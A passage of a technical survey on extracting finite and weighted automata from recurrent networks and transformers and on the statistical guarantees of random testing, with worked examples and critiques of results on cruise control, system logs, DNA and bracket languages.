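Mayr and colleagues tried both routes on their network for a car's cruise control. They trained it on 200,000 sequences of up to 16 actions, and it reached 99.91 percent accuracy on 16,000 test sequences. The rule allows a brake action only if the driver has accelerated since the previous brake, or since the start if there was none. With δ = 0.01 throughout, the results were:

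| Requested ε | On-the-fly check: random words, mean time | Extraction: runs finished within 200 s | Mean achieved tolerance | Extracted DFAs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 669 words, 0.004 s | 4 of 5 | 0.073 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 6,685 words, 0.075 s | 3 of 5 | 0.227 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 66,847 words, 0.497 s | 0 of 5 | none | none |

Every on-the-fly run finished within a second and found no violation. The extracted DFAs all exceeded the cap on states, and five of them accepted sequences that the rule forbids. When Mayr and colleagues submitted these sequences to the network, it rejected every one, so the violations were mistakes in the surrogates.

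The achieved tolerances in the table are the loose values ε̃(k) for DFAs that fail their last test. The 2020 analysis gives 0.05 and 0.03 for the same runs, using a formula that doesn't account for repeated attempts. With either set of values, the surrogate may be wrong on several percent of random words, so it can't show whether the network breaks a rule about rare words.

Mayr and colleagues then drew two million random sequences for each of the five DFAs. They found no sequence that the rule forbade but both the network and the DFA accepted. For each DFA considered separately, this gives 99 percent confidence that the probability of drawing such a sequence is at most about 2.3 in a million. The bound does not cover forbidden sequences that the network accepts but the DFA rejects.

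In these runs, L\* proposed a DFA that rejects everything, and the rest of the on-the-fly check was random testing, so the check's speed doesn't show an advantage of learning. Testing 461 words instead of 669 would have been enough to support the claim. An empty result can come only from the first test, so the tester doesn't have to reserve part of δ for later ones.

The bound is weaker for accepted sequences alone, as it is for any rare group of sequences, so it would also help to know how many of the random sequences the network accepted. If a network accepts 1 percent of random sequences, ε = 0.001 allows one in ten accepted sequences to be a violation.

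### Planted faults in an online shop

For the online shop, Mayr and colleagues added faulty sequences to the 100,000 training sequences on purpose, and trained the network until it accepted them. It then made no errors on 16,000 test sequences. They checked two rules:

- A customer must not buy the contents of an empty cart.
- A customer must not click the buy button twice in a row.

The on-the-fly check found violations of both rules. The average time to the first violation ranged, depending on ε, from 1 to 4 seconds for the empty cart and from 37 to 81 seconds for the double click. One double-click run ended after 0.002 seconds, so it probably returned an empty result. The DFA for the first rule shows a short path to the fault, in which the customer opens a session, lists the available products and buys. According to Mayr and colleagues, listing the products in an open session led to a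 violation every time, which gives a developer a specific step to examine.

Completing a DFA of the violations took between 103 and 428 seconds on average, whereas extracting a DFA of the whole network took between 8 and 36 seconds. Mayr and colleagues did not check the extracted DFAs against the rules. Doing so, and then testing the network on any forbidden words found, might well have revealed the same faults sooner. Learning the set of violations V directly can be harder than learning the model, because V can be more complicated than the model's language.

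### Comparing two networks

The rule can also be that two networks always agree. V is then the set of words on which their answers differ, and answering a membership query means running both networks.

Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the fifth Tomita grammar, which is another of the small benchmark languages, and a second network on only part of that language. Both passed a check that they accept nothing outside the grammar, at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001. A search for differences between the two networks returned a non-empty DFA, and the researchers found that the second network rejects the empty word. Two networks can pass the same check without being equivalent because it does not test whether they reject words that the grammar allows.

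L\* submits the empty word first, so the search could find this difference before any random test. L\*'s own queries can also find differences on very short words that random testing might miss.

### System logs and DNA

The next two networks learned from real data, so nobody had a correct automaton to compare them with.

The first reads logs from a distributed file system, in which each symbol is one of 29 message types. Mayr and colleagues trained it on 4,856 normal logs to predict the next message. They classify a log as normal if the network gives the whole log a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. On 33,600 test logs, half of them abnormal, this classifier made errors on 2.65 percent but never passed an abnormal log as normal. The researchers checked two patterns from the training data:

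- Thirteen message types never occur in the normal training logs, so the classifier should reject any log that contains one. Every run found violations, the first after 5.6 seconds on average at ε = δ = 0.01 and after 1.3 seconds at ε = δ = 0.001. The DFA from one run shows that the classifier can accept logs with one of these types among the first two messages.
- No log that the classifier accepts should contain message types 4 and 21 more than five times in total. Tests of 600 and 8,295 random logs found no violation.

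The fixed threshold may explain the first result. The probability of a log is a product with one factor per message, so short logs tend to get higher values. Even if a network assigned equal probability to all 29 message types, any log of four messages would have a probability of about 1.4 in a million, which is above the threshold. The violations might therefore come from the threshold rather than from anything the network learned about those message types. A developer could test this by checking only logs of ten messages, the length used in training.

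The second network classifies stretches of human DNA, 50 bases long, by whether they contain a TATA box, a short region that marks where the cell starts to read a gene. Mayr and colleagues trained it on 2,067 sequences with a box and 14,388 without, until it classified all of them correctly. The rule, a short Python program, requires more A's and T's than C's and G's in six particular positions. Every attempt to extract a DFA of the network ran out of time, but the on-the-fly check finished:

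| ε = δ | Random sequences | Mean time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 5 s | none |
| 0.001 | 8,295 | 66 s | none |
| 0.0001 | 105,967 | 868 s | none |

About 66 percent of uniformly random sequences fail the Python test, so the largest sample contained roughly 69,500 sequences that the network should reject, and it rejected them all. In 2020 Mayr and colleagues concluded that the network is "a probably correct approximation of the property". That conclusion is too strong, because they checked only whether the network rejects sequences that break the rule. A network that rejects every DNA sequence would also have passed. They would also have needed to test whether the network accepts sequences that satisfy the rule.

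### Checking each surrogate as L\* builds it

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues combine the two routes in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), the extended version of *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They learn a surrogate S of the network and, after every revision, check S against the rule, which must be a DFA.

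1. L\* proposes a surrogate S.
2. A program looks for a word that S accepts and the rule forbids.
3. If there is one, the tester submits it to the network. If the network accepts it, the search ends with a proven violation. Otherwise S is wrong about that word, and L\* uses it as a counterexample.
4. If there is none, random tests look for words that the network accepts and S rejects. Any such word goes back to L\*. If the tests find none, the search ends and reports that the network meets the rule.

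False alarms like those for the cruise controller therefore improve the surrogate instead of ending the search.

The guarantee has the same asymmetry as the on-the-fly check. When the search succeeds, the rule allows every word that S accepts. Any word that the network accepts in violation of the rule must therefore be one that S rejects, and the random tests bound the probability of such words by ε. The tests don't check for words that S accepts and the network rejects, so there may be many of them. S can therefore be a poor explanation of the network even when it supports a claim about the rule.

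Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. They trained 30 networks on random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols, and wrote 138 rules that a perfectly trained network would meet. With ε = δ = 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes, the results were:

| Method | Rules with a proven violation | Mean time | Mean length of the violation | Mean membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
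| Random testing only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check each surrogate | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting first is clearly the worst choice here. The comparison with random testing is less clear, because random testing found more violations and was slowed by an unnecessarily large test. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set the test's size with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 16.6 million words at these settings, although about 15,200 words without a violation give the same guarantee. The reported query counts imply that at least 14 of the 16 runs that found no violation hit the time limit, and these runs account for about two thirds of the 92 seconds. A shorter test would have saved most of that time but might have missed some of the 122 violations.

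The surrogate is again mainly useful for describing the failure. In one case the method found the forbidden word abcee, and the surrogate contained a loop on abce. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all of these words. An automated version of this search found such a pattern for 81 of the 109 violations. A pattern counted if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions were violations.

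A very crude surrogate can be enough to find a fault. Seven further networks classified whether a sequence of people could be a chain of contacts, a task relevant to tracing infections. In all seven cases, a two-state surrogate led to a violation only two symbols long, in 0.41 seconds on average. The networks had accepted contacts between people who never met in the data. Random testing took about as long to find violations, but these had up to 71 symbols.

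Khmelnitsky and colleagues also apply the method to robustness, which requires that small changes to a word not change the network's answer. Their definition has the same weakness as LEXR's for rare regions, because it measures failures as a share of all words drawn from D. For a word of 50 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, about 2.4 million words differ from it in at most five places. Even if D were uniform over words of that length alone, these words would have a total probability of about 2 in a billion, so every network would count as robust at the ε = 0.01 used in the experiments. Two of the methods in their comparison avoid this by drawing test words only from those close to the original.

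## What can be guaranteed for models that output probabilities?

A language model reads the beginning of a string and returns a probability for every symbol that could come next, including a special symbol that ends the string. No surrogate reproduces these probabilities exactly. If the language model gives the next symbol a probability of 0.3217 and the surrogate gives it 0.32, a test for exact agreement counts this as a disagreement. Such small differences occur on almost every input, so even an excellent surrogate would have a disagreement error close to 1.

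The tester therefore needs a distance d between two answers and a tolerance t. A word counts as a disagreement only if the distance on it exceeds t, and the earlier arithmetic then applies unchanged. After 60 fresh words without a disagreement, the tester has 95 percent confidence that

$$\Pr_{w\sim D}[\,d(w) > t\,] \le 0.05$$

The guarantee now has two tolerances, t for how far off an answer may be and ε for how often the error may exceed t. How useful the guarantee is depends mainly on the choice of d.

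### Four distances

P(x) is the probability that the model generates the string x, and P(σ | u) is the probability that the next symbol after the prefix u is σ. P(x) is the product of the next-symbol probabilities along x, including that of the end symbol. The surrogate's corresponding probabilities are π(x) and π(σ | u).

- The next-symbol difference after u is the largest value of |P(σ | u) − π(σ | u)| over all symbols σ.
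- The whole-string difference is |P(x) − π(x)| for one string x.
- Total variation, used earlier to compare test distributions, is half the sum of |P(x) − π(x)| over all strings.
- KL divergence is the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/π(x)) over all strings. It is infinite if the surrogate rules out a string that the model can generate.

Suppose the model writes n symbols, each a or b with probability 0.5, while the surrogate gives a a probability of 0.55 every time.

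| Length n | Next-symbol difference | Largest whole-string difference | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 10⁻²⁶⁰ | 0.89 | 5.0 |

Small errors in next-symbol probabilities accumulate over a string. At length 1,000, the surrogate produces about 550 a's and the model about 500, so a single string is usually enough to tell which of them generated it. KL divergence grows in proportion to the length because the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. Total variation grows more slowly here and cannot exceed 1.

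The difference in whole-string probability instead shrinks as strings get longer, because the model and the surrogate both give every long string a low probability. But the surrogate gives the string of 100 a's about 13,800 times the probability that the model does, and an absolute difference doesn't show this ratio.

The next-symbol difference also has a weakness, which is that it can be small for very different distributions when the alphabet is large. Suppose one distribution gives probability 0.1 to each of ten symbols, and another gives probability 0.1 to each of ten different symbols. The two distributions have no symbols in common, but their next-symbol difference is only 0.1.

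### Extracting a PDFA with a tolerance

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a DFA whose states carry next-symbol probabilities instead of accept/reject labels. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L\* to learn a PDFA from a black-box language model. Each cell of the observation table contains the probability of the last symbol of a suffix, given the prefix and the rest of the suffix. Whole-string probabilities would work poorly because they are all close to zero for long strings, so the rows would look alike.

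Two rows count as equal if they differ by at most t in every column. (Weiss and colleagues call the largest difference between two rows "total variation", but it is the next-symbol difference defined above.) Without a tolerance, L\* might need a new state for almost every prefix, because a recurrent network's probabilities keep changing slightly.

The tolerance creates a problem that L\* does not have. In their worked example with t = 0.1, three prefixes have identical next-symbol probabilities, and their rows differ only in the columns for two longer endings:

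| Prefix | Ending aa | Ending ba |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aaa | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The row of aaa is within the tolerance of both other rows, but those two differ by 0.2 in the last column, so all three can't share a state. The table doesn't determine which of the others aaa should join. The algorithm first groups similar rows with a standard clustering method, then splits groups until all rows in a group are within t of each other and each symbol leads from a group to only one other group. In this example it puts aaa with aa.

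Whenever the search stops, even if it runs out of time, the result is a valid PDFA, with one transition per symbol and probabilities that add up to 1, and it is within t of the network after every prefix in the table. If the PDFA passed an exact equivalence query, it would be within t of the network after every possible prefix.

In the experiments, Weiss and colleagues instead compared the two models on up to 500 sampled strings and all their prefixes. They state no ε or δ for this test, but we can calculate them. If the third proposed PDFA passes on 500 fresh strings from the network, Angluin's schedule gives 95 percent confidence that the PDFA is off by more than t at some point in at most about 1 percent of the strings the network generates.

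The method recovered the correct structure for three networks trained on automata with four, five and nine states, and for seven more trained on probabilistic versions of the Tomita grammars. It did much worse on networks trained on data from the SPiCe sequence-prediction competition. In the table below, an error is a prediction where the surrogate's most likely next symbol differs from the network's. The weighted automaton comes from the method after next. An n-gram model uses a table of frequencies to predict the next symbol from the last few.

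| SPiCe problem | Symbols | PDFA states | PDFA errors | Weighted automaton errors | n-gram errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with t = 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 37.6% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| 1, with t = 0.05 | 20 | 152 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 962 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| 4 (English verbs) | 33 | 4,999 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

The first row shows the only one of the ten SPiCe problems for which a PDFA passed its test. That PDFA has a single state, so it makes the same prediction whatever symbols came before. With 20 symbols, a tolerance of 0.1 is too coarse to rule this out, as the example of the two sets of ten symbols suggests. The certificate may well be true, but the surrogate predicts the wrong symbol more than a third of the time. Weiss and colleagues recommend starting with a large t and reducing it if a PDFA passes too quickly.

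### Replacing the tolerance with classes

Mayr, Yovine and Carrasco have worked on avoiding arbitrary groupings. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr and Yovine, 2022) proposes QuaNT, a learner that rounds next-symbol probabilities into intervals before comparing them and stores its observations in a tree. This rounding, or quantization, divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two next-symbol distributions belong to the same class if every symbol's probability falls in the same interval under both.

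Belonging to the same class is transitive: if u matches v and v matches w, then u matches w. It also implies a next-symbol difference of at most 1/κ, as Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) prove in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*. They define two prefixes u and v as equivalent when the model's answers stay in the same class however both are continued:

$$u \equiv v \iff \text{for every } w \in \Sigma^*,\; M(uw) \text{ and } M(vw) \text{ are in the same class}$$

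Appending the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes leaves them equivalent, so each equivalence class can serve as a state. If there are finitely many classes, the paper calls the model regular, and the paper's version of L\* finds the automaton of these classes. The grouping is unique, so two correct runs at the same κ must give the same states. This proof requires exact equivalence queries. With random tests instead, different runs may still produce different automata, as happened with DFAs.

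Quantization can put nearly equal probabilities in different intervals. With κ = 10, the probabilities 0.31 and 0.39 fall in the same interval, but 0.399 and 0.401 do not. Describing a network whose probabilities often lie near a border may therefore require many states that reflect no important difference. Weiss and colleagues considered quantization but preferred the tolerance for this reason.

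However, Carrasco and colleagues show that a learner using a tolerance t can miss a good surrogate. Take a model whose only symbol is a. After n a's, the probability of another a is 0.4 if n is 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, with steadily growing gaps, and 0.6 otherwise. A one-state PDFA that always uses 0.5 is within t = 0.15 everywhere. But for any two prefixes whose lengths are in that sequence, adding some number of a's to both leads to 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other, a difference greater than t. A learner that only merges prefixes with similar futures would therefore need infinitely many states, even though one is enough.

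This model is still hard with quantization. At κ = 7, which guarantees a difference of at most 0.143, the values 0.4 and 0.6 fall in different intervals and the number of classes is again infinite. Unlike with a tolerance, no PDFA then gives an answer in the right class everywhere. Carrasco and colleagues prove more generally that, with classes, a suitable PDFA exists exactly when the model is regular, so the learner cannot miss an existing one as it can with a tolerance.

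Distributions can also be grouped into classes without using their exact probabilities, for example by their r most likely symbols or by the ranking of these symbols. This may be enough for a reader who only wants to know what the model would choose. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) adds a requirement that two distributions in the same class allow the same symbols. Otherwise probabilities of 0 and 0.001 can fall in the same interval, although only 0 makes the symbol impossible. This matters when someone uses the automaton to check whether the model can ever produce a forbidden string.

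### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A weighted automaton assigns a number to a string by multiplying matrices. It has a row vector α₀ of starting weights, a matrix M_σ for each symbol σ, and a column vector α∞ of final weights. Its value on the string ab is α₀ M_a M_b α∞. Unlike a PDFA, it can be in several states at once with different weights, and the weights may be negative.

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, extract such an automaton from a black box that assigns numbers to strings. They use the Hankel matrix of the black box's function f. Its rows are prefixes, its columns are endings, and the cell for u and v contains f(uv). It resembles the observation table of L\*, but it is infinite, and its cells contain numbers for whole strings. A classical theorem states that some weighted automaton computes f if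 and only if this matrix has finite rank, and that the rank is then the smallest possible number of states. (The rank is the number of rows that no combination of the others can replace.)

Consider a model that writes one a, then keeps adding a's, stopping with probability 0.5 after each. It gives the empty string λ a probability of 0, and a, aa and aaa probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The part of the Hankel matrix with prefixes λ and a and endings λ and a is H. The matrix H_a contains the values with an extra a in the middle:

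$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_a=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac18\end{pmatrix}$$

H has rank 2, so the automaton needs two states. One valid choice takes the first row of H as the starting weights and (1, 0) as the final weights, and calculates

$$M_a = H^{-1}H_a=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac18\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

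The value for λ is (0, ½) times (1, 0), which is 0. Multiplying the starting weights by M_a gives (½, ¼), so the value for a is ½. Multiplying again gives (¼, ⅛), so the value for aa is ¼. Four queries determine the model's probabilities for every length.

This works because the small matrix has the same rank as the full one. In general nobody can check this from outside, since a larger matrix might reveal more states. Real networks also rarely have a Hankel matrix of small finite rank, so Ayache and colleagues choose a rank r and keep only the r strongest components of the matrix (its truncated singular value decomposition). In the example, r = 1 gives values of about 0.243, 0.193 and 0.154 for λ, a and aa instead of 0, 0.5 and 0.25. The values for strings of all lengths add up to 1.19, so they are no longer probabilities.

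The extraction is exact if the rank is finite, the chosen prefixes and endings capture the full rank, and the model's answers contain no noise. If any of these conditions fails, the formulas don't guarantee accurate values, or even positive ones. A test on fresh random inputs can still bound how often the automaton's value differs from the model's by more than t.

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks trained on 48 synthetic problems and two real datasets. On 46 of the synthetic problems, the automaton's perplexity, a measure based on log probabilities, was very close to the network's. But for each problem they picked the best of up to 100 ranks and several matrix sizes using the same strings they report results on. A guarantee would require testing the chosen automaton on new strings.

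The perplexity results also hide many negative values from the automaton, which Ayache and colleagues replace with 10⁻³⁰ so that they can take logarithms. On truck fuel-consumption data, more than 40 percent of the evaluation strings had negative values at high ranks, while the perplexity stayed close to the best possible. They conclude that the network assigns these strings extremely low probabilities. This is probably true of each string, but their formula weights a string by its probability, so it barely counts improbable strings even if they make up most of the network's output. An estimate of KL divergence based on strings sampled from the network should count each string equally. If 40 percent of the sampled strings had a probability of one in a million under the network and 10⁻³⁰ under the automaton, they alone would add about 32 bits to the estimate.

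### A bound on whole strings

Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees*, set out to bound the probability of a whole string, which they consider more intuitive than a bound on each transition. Their learner stores the network's answers in a tree and merges branches into states. It allows a merge only if the resulting probabilities of the strings seen so far stay close to the network's. The aim is a PDFA with

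$$|P(x)-\pi(x)| \le \mu \quad\text{for every string } x$$

Baumgartner and Verwer prove that the learner terminates with such a PDFA, with at most n states, if the network itself behaves like a PDFA with n states and answers without noise. The proof also uses exact equivalence queries. They acknowledge that real systems are often more complex than a PDFA, and suggest limiting the length of the strings to cover in those cases.

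Even a bound that holds for every string may guarantee very little. Suppose the model writes exactly ten symbols, each chosen uniformly from 20. Each string it can produce then has probability 20⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If μ = 10⁻¹⁰, a surrogate can assign zero to all of these strings and stay within the bound. For example, a surrogate that always writes eleven uniformly chosen symbols satisfies the bound for every string but shares no outputs with the model. Its total variation from the model is 1, the maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. Guaranteeing a total variation of 0.05 by adding up the errors on all strings of length ten would require μ to be about 10⁻¹⁴, and each additional symbol would require a μ 20 times smaller.

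The experiments show the same weakness. Baumgartner and Verwer trained recurrent networks on network traffic and on logs from a distributed file system and a supercomputer, then extracted PDFAs for several values of μ:

| Data | μ | States | Largest error on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 10⁻³ | 14 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Network traffic | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3,644 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| File system | 10⁻³ | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
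| File system | 10⁻⁷ | 14 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Supercomputer | 10⁻³ | 16 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Supercomputer | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3,500 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |

The one-state PDFA for the file system has errors of about one in a million, far below μ. But Baumgartner and Verwer also used the models to detect abnormal logs, and measured how often an abnormal log got a higher anomaly score than a normal one. The network ranked such pairs correctly 99 percent of the time and the one-state PDFA only 40 percent, which is worse than guessing. The 14-state PDFA reached 92 percent. For one abnormal log, it also showed that the improbable step was message 28 after messages 17, 26 and 26, a sequence that never occurs in the training data.

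In nine of the eleven runs with reported errors, the largest error on the test data exceeds μ. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because random strings took the place of the exact equivalence query. The test picks a length uniformly and then each symbol uniformly, and such strings look nothing like real logs. One of the supercomputer PDFAs badly underestimates the probability of message 314 repeated ten times, which is common in the test data. With 321 message types, a uniformly random string of length ten is this one with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁵. (The largest supercomputer run also hit the limit on states, after which the learner makes the remaining merges regardless of μ.)

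A companion paper by Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, deals with black boxes that return only whole-string probabilities. The learner estimates next-symbol probabilities from these and accepts a PDFA if it finds no error above μ = 0.0001 on 10,000 random strings. On ten networks from the 2023 extraction competition, it produced PDFAs with 10 to 91 states, compared with 55 to 1,412 for the winners, but with larger errors. In eight of the ten cases, the reported mean squared error is above μ², so some of the competition's test strings must have errors above μ.

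### From a one-layer transformer to an automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, attempt to bring these methods to transformers. They consider a transformer with a single attention layer. From each symbol i it computes a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, and from the last symbol n it computes a query vector q_n. Its output depends on a weighted average of the values:

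$$h_n=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,e^{q_n\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{q_n\cdot k_i}}$$

Agarwal and colleagues show that a recurrent network can compute this average one symbol at a time by keeping running totals. They then propose using the Hankel matrix to extract a weighted automaton from the network.

However, their recurrence uses q_n from the first step, and q_n depends on the last symbol. An automaton has to process the first symbol before it knows the last one, so the construction gives a different recurrence for each possible last symbol, not one for all inputs. In this simple transformer the gap can be closed. A network can keep a separate pair of totals for every symbol of the alphabet and use the pair that belongs to the last symbol read. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models use as symbols), this takes 50,000 pairs. It does not work for transformers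 with several layers or with information about positions, because the query can then take a different value for each text. (The published recurrence also divides by the normalising total twice, which one can fix by leaving out the final division.)

Even the repaired recurrence may have no exact weighted automaton. Let all the weights e^(q·k) be equal, and let the value be 1 for a and 0 for b. The transformer then returns the share of a's in the string, so its value for i a's followed by j b's is i/(i + j). For every n, the block of the Hankel matrix with prefixes a, aa, …, aⁿ and suffixes b, bb, …, bⁿ has rank n. The full matrix therefore has infinite rank, so no weighted automaton with finitely many states computes this average for strings of all lengths.

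The remaining option is an approximation for strings up to some length θ. Agarwal and colleagues bound its error in terms of the error in the truncated matrix, but that matrix has a row and a column for every string up to length θ. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. They did not implement the method, and they describe the exponential growth with θ as its fundamental obstacle.

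### How many samples does an identity test need?

Agarwal and colleagues also propose an identity test, which checks whether a black box's distribution over strings, P, is close to the distribution Q of a given weighted automaton. It needs only sampled strings, not their probabilities. The test should accept if the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all strings, which is twice the total variation distance, is below ε, and reject if it is above ε. It first checks that strings longer than θ are rare, then ignores them and compares how often the remaining strings occur.

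No test based on a finite sample can meet this requirement, because the sample can't distinguish a distance just below ε from one just above. The proof relies on an existing test that accepts distances below ε/3, rejects distances above ε, and guarantees neither result in between. The proof fills this gap by assuming that if the total distance is below ε and long strings contribute at most 2ε/3, then short strings contribute less than ε/3. This is false, because short strings may contribute almost ε when long strings contribute nothing. A correct version of the test must allow either answer over some range of distances.

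The rule for choosing θ is also wrong as stated. For a one-state automaton that adds another symbol with probability 0.99 and otherwise stops, the formula gives θ = 1 when ε = 0.1. Fewer than 3.4 percent of strings should then be longer than θ, but 98 percent are. The correct value is 338. The formula seems to contain 1 − ρ where it needs ρ, the rate at which long strings become rare.

If k is the number of strings up to length θ, the stated number of samples is proportional to

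$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{k}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac1\delta$$

For 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, k is about 2.5 billion. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 5 million and the second about 346 million, so the test needs about 350 million samples, times an unspecified constant. For θ = 3, it needs about 12 trillion. The test also assumes that almost all of the model's texts are no longer than θ, so lengths of 2 or 3 tokens are useless for a language model.

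### When the tester can read the probabilities

The cost falls dramatically if the black box also reveals the probability of each string it generates. Total variation is then an average over the model's own strings:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\pi(x)}{P(x)}\right)\right]$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. If a tester draws 600 fresh strings from the model, calculates both probabilities for each and averages the terms, they can be 95 percent confident that the total variation is at most 0.05 above the average. This sample size does not depend on the vocabulary or the length of the strings. For the surrogate that writes eleven symbols instead of ten, every term is 1, so the average is also 1.

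This requires a surrogate whose probabilities add up to 1. A PDFA meets this condition if it can reach the end of a string from every state, but an extracted weighted automaton may not. The tester also needs every next-symbol probability along each sampled string, but some services return only text. The method does not bound KL divergence, because a single string that the surrogate gives almost no probability can change the average by any amount.

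A bound on the total variation between a PDFA and the model also limits how often the model can violate a requirement. If the PDFA produces a forbidden string 1 percent of the time and the total variation is at most 0.1, the model does so at most 11 percent of the time. The bound applies to strings the model generates without a prompt. After a prompt that the model would rarely have generated itself, its distribution may differ much more from the PDFA's.

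## Do the guarantees reach transformers, nested structure and numeric data?

Random tests compare only the surrogate's answers with the model's, so they give the same guarantee for a transformer as for a recurrent network. The difficulty is finding a surrogate that passes. L\* produces only DFAs, and no small DFA closely approximates a model that matches deeply nested brackets of several types.

A large alphabet is a separate obstacle, because the observation table needs a row for every pair of state and symbol. With ten states and a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 500,000 rows, and each new column takes another 500,000 queries.

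### Brackets as trees

In a paper they present as work in progress, da Silva and Yovine extract surrogates for data with nested structure, such as arithmetic expressions or program code. The user first sorts the alphabet into opening, closing and neutral symbols. A program can then turn any well-formed word, meaning one whose brackets all match, into a tree. Write a for an opening bracket, b for a closing one, λ for the empty word and □ for a leaf. If w₁ is the text inside the first pair of brackets and w₂ is everything after that pair, the encoding φ is

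$$\varphi(\lambda)=\square,\qquad \varphi(a\,w_1\,b\,w_2)=a\big(\varphi(w_1),\;b(\varphi(w_2))\big)$$

The word aabb, or (()), becomes a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)). Reading the labels from the top down and from left to right gives aabb again.

A tree automaton works upwards from the leaves. It gives each node a state that depends on the node's symbol and on the states of its children. Two states are enough for balanced brackets of any depth:

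| Node | States of its children | State of the node |
|---|---|---|
| □ | none | "word" |
| b | "word" | "rest" |
| a | "word" on the left, "rest" on the right | "word" |

The automaton accepts a tree if the top node has the state "word" and rejects any tree with a combination that is not in the table. Two types of bracket need three states, one "word" and a separate "rest" for each type. A DFA that is correct only up to depth ten would need 2,048 states.

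Visibly pushdown languages are the sets of well-formed words that tree automata can recognise in this way. A version of L\* for trees can learn these languages from yes/no answers. An earlier learner, VPL\*, found counterexamples partly by searching the internal states of a recurrent network. Da Silva and Yovine draw random trees instead, on the same schedule as for words, so their learner also works on transformers.

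### Inputs that the earlier learner ignored

Many trees do not encode a well-formed word. For these, VPL\* records "no" without querying the model. This is correct if the model accepts only well-formed words, but otherwise VPL\* misses the mismatched words that the model accepts. The random test uses the same automatic "no", so its certificate doesn't cover the model's behaviour on mismatched words.

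Da Silva and Yovine use the term "witness" for a mismatched word that the model accepts. A single witness proves that the model's language is not a visibly pushdown language over the chosen brackets, because such a language contains only well-formed words. They compared two learners on 18 targets. The "gated" learner keeps the automatic "no" for mismatched words and only logs witnesses. The "hybrid" learner queries the model on mismatched words and learns from the results.

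| Target | States, gated / hybrid | Witnesses among mismatched queries, gated | Same, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 benchmark languages | 1 to 4, identical | 0 of 24,228 | 0 of 24,228 |
| Accepts every word | 2 / 21 | 684 of 684 | 33,478 of 33,478 |
| Balanced words, with or without an extra ) in front | 2 / 12 | 134 of 708 | 1,777 of 8,576 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | 2 / 53 | 33 of 78 | 9,535 of 12,001 |

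For the transformer, the gated learner returned exactly the grammar of balanced brackets, even though the transformer accepts thousands of unbalanced words, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones. Someone who saw only the grammar would wrongly conclude that the transformer had learned the rule. The gated learner would return the same grammar for a model that accepts every string of brackets.

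The last row also shows that the witness rate carries no PAC bound, as warned earlier. The rate is 42 percent for one learner and 79 percent for the other, although the transformer is the same. A separate random sample would easily give a bound here, since almost all random bracket strings of length 20 are mismatched.

The two learners seem to agree on well-formed words. Da Silva and Yovine compared the learners' grammars using 2,000 random trees and found no difference for any target, though they have not proved that this always holds. The sample may be weaker evidence than its size suggests. If the tree generator picks a, b or □ with equal probability at each node, only about 27 of the 2,000 trees encode a non-empty word, and about 25 of those encode ab.

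Such a generator would also weaken the certificate. Non-empty well-formed words would have a total probability of 1.3 percent, so an automaton that accepts only the empty word could meet the tolerance for the gated learner at ε = 0.05, the setting for the transformer. Da Silva and Yovine used ε = 0.005 for the other targets, but an automaton that accepts only the empty word and ab would meet even that tolerance.

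### Sequences of numbers

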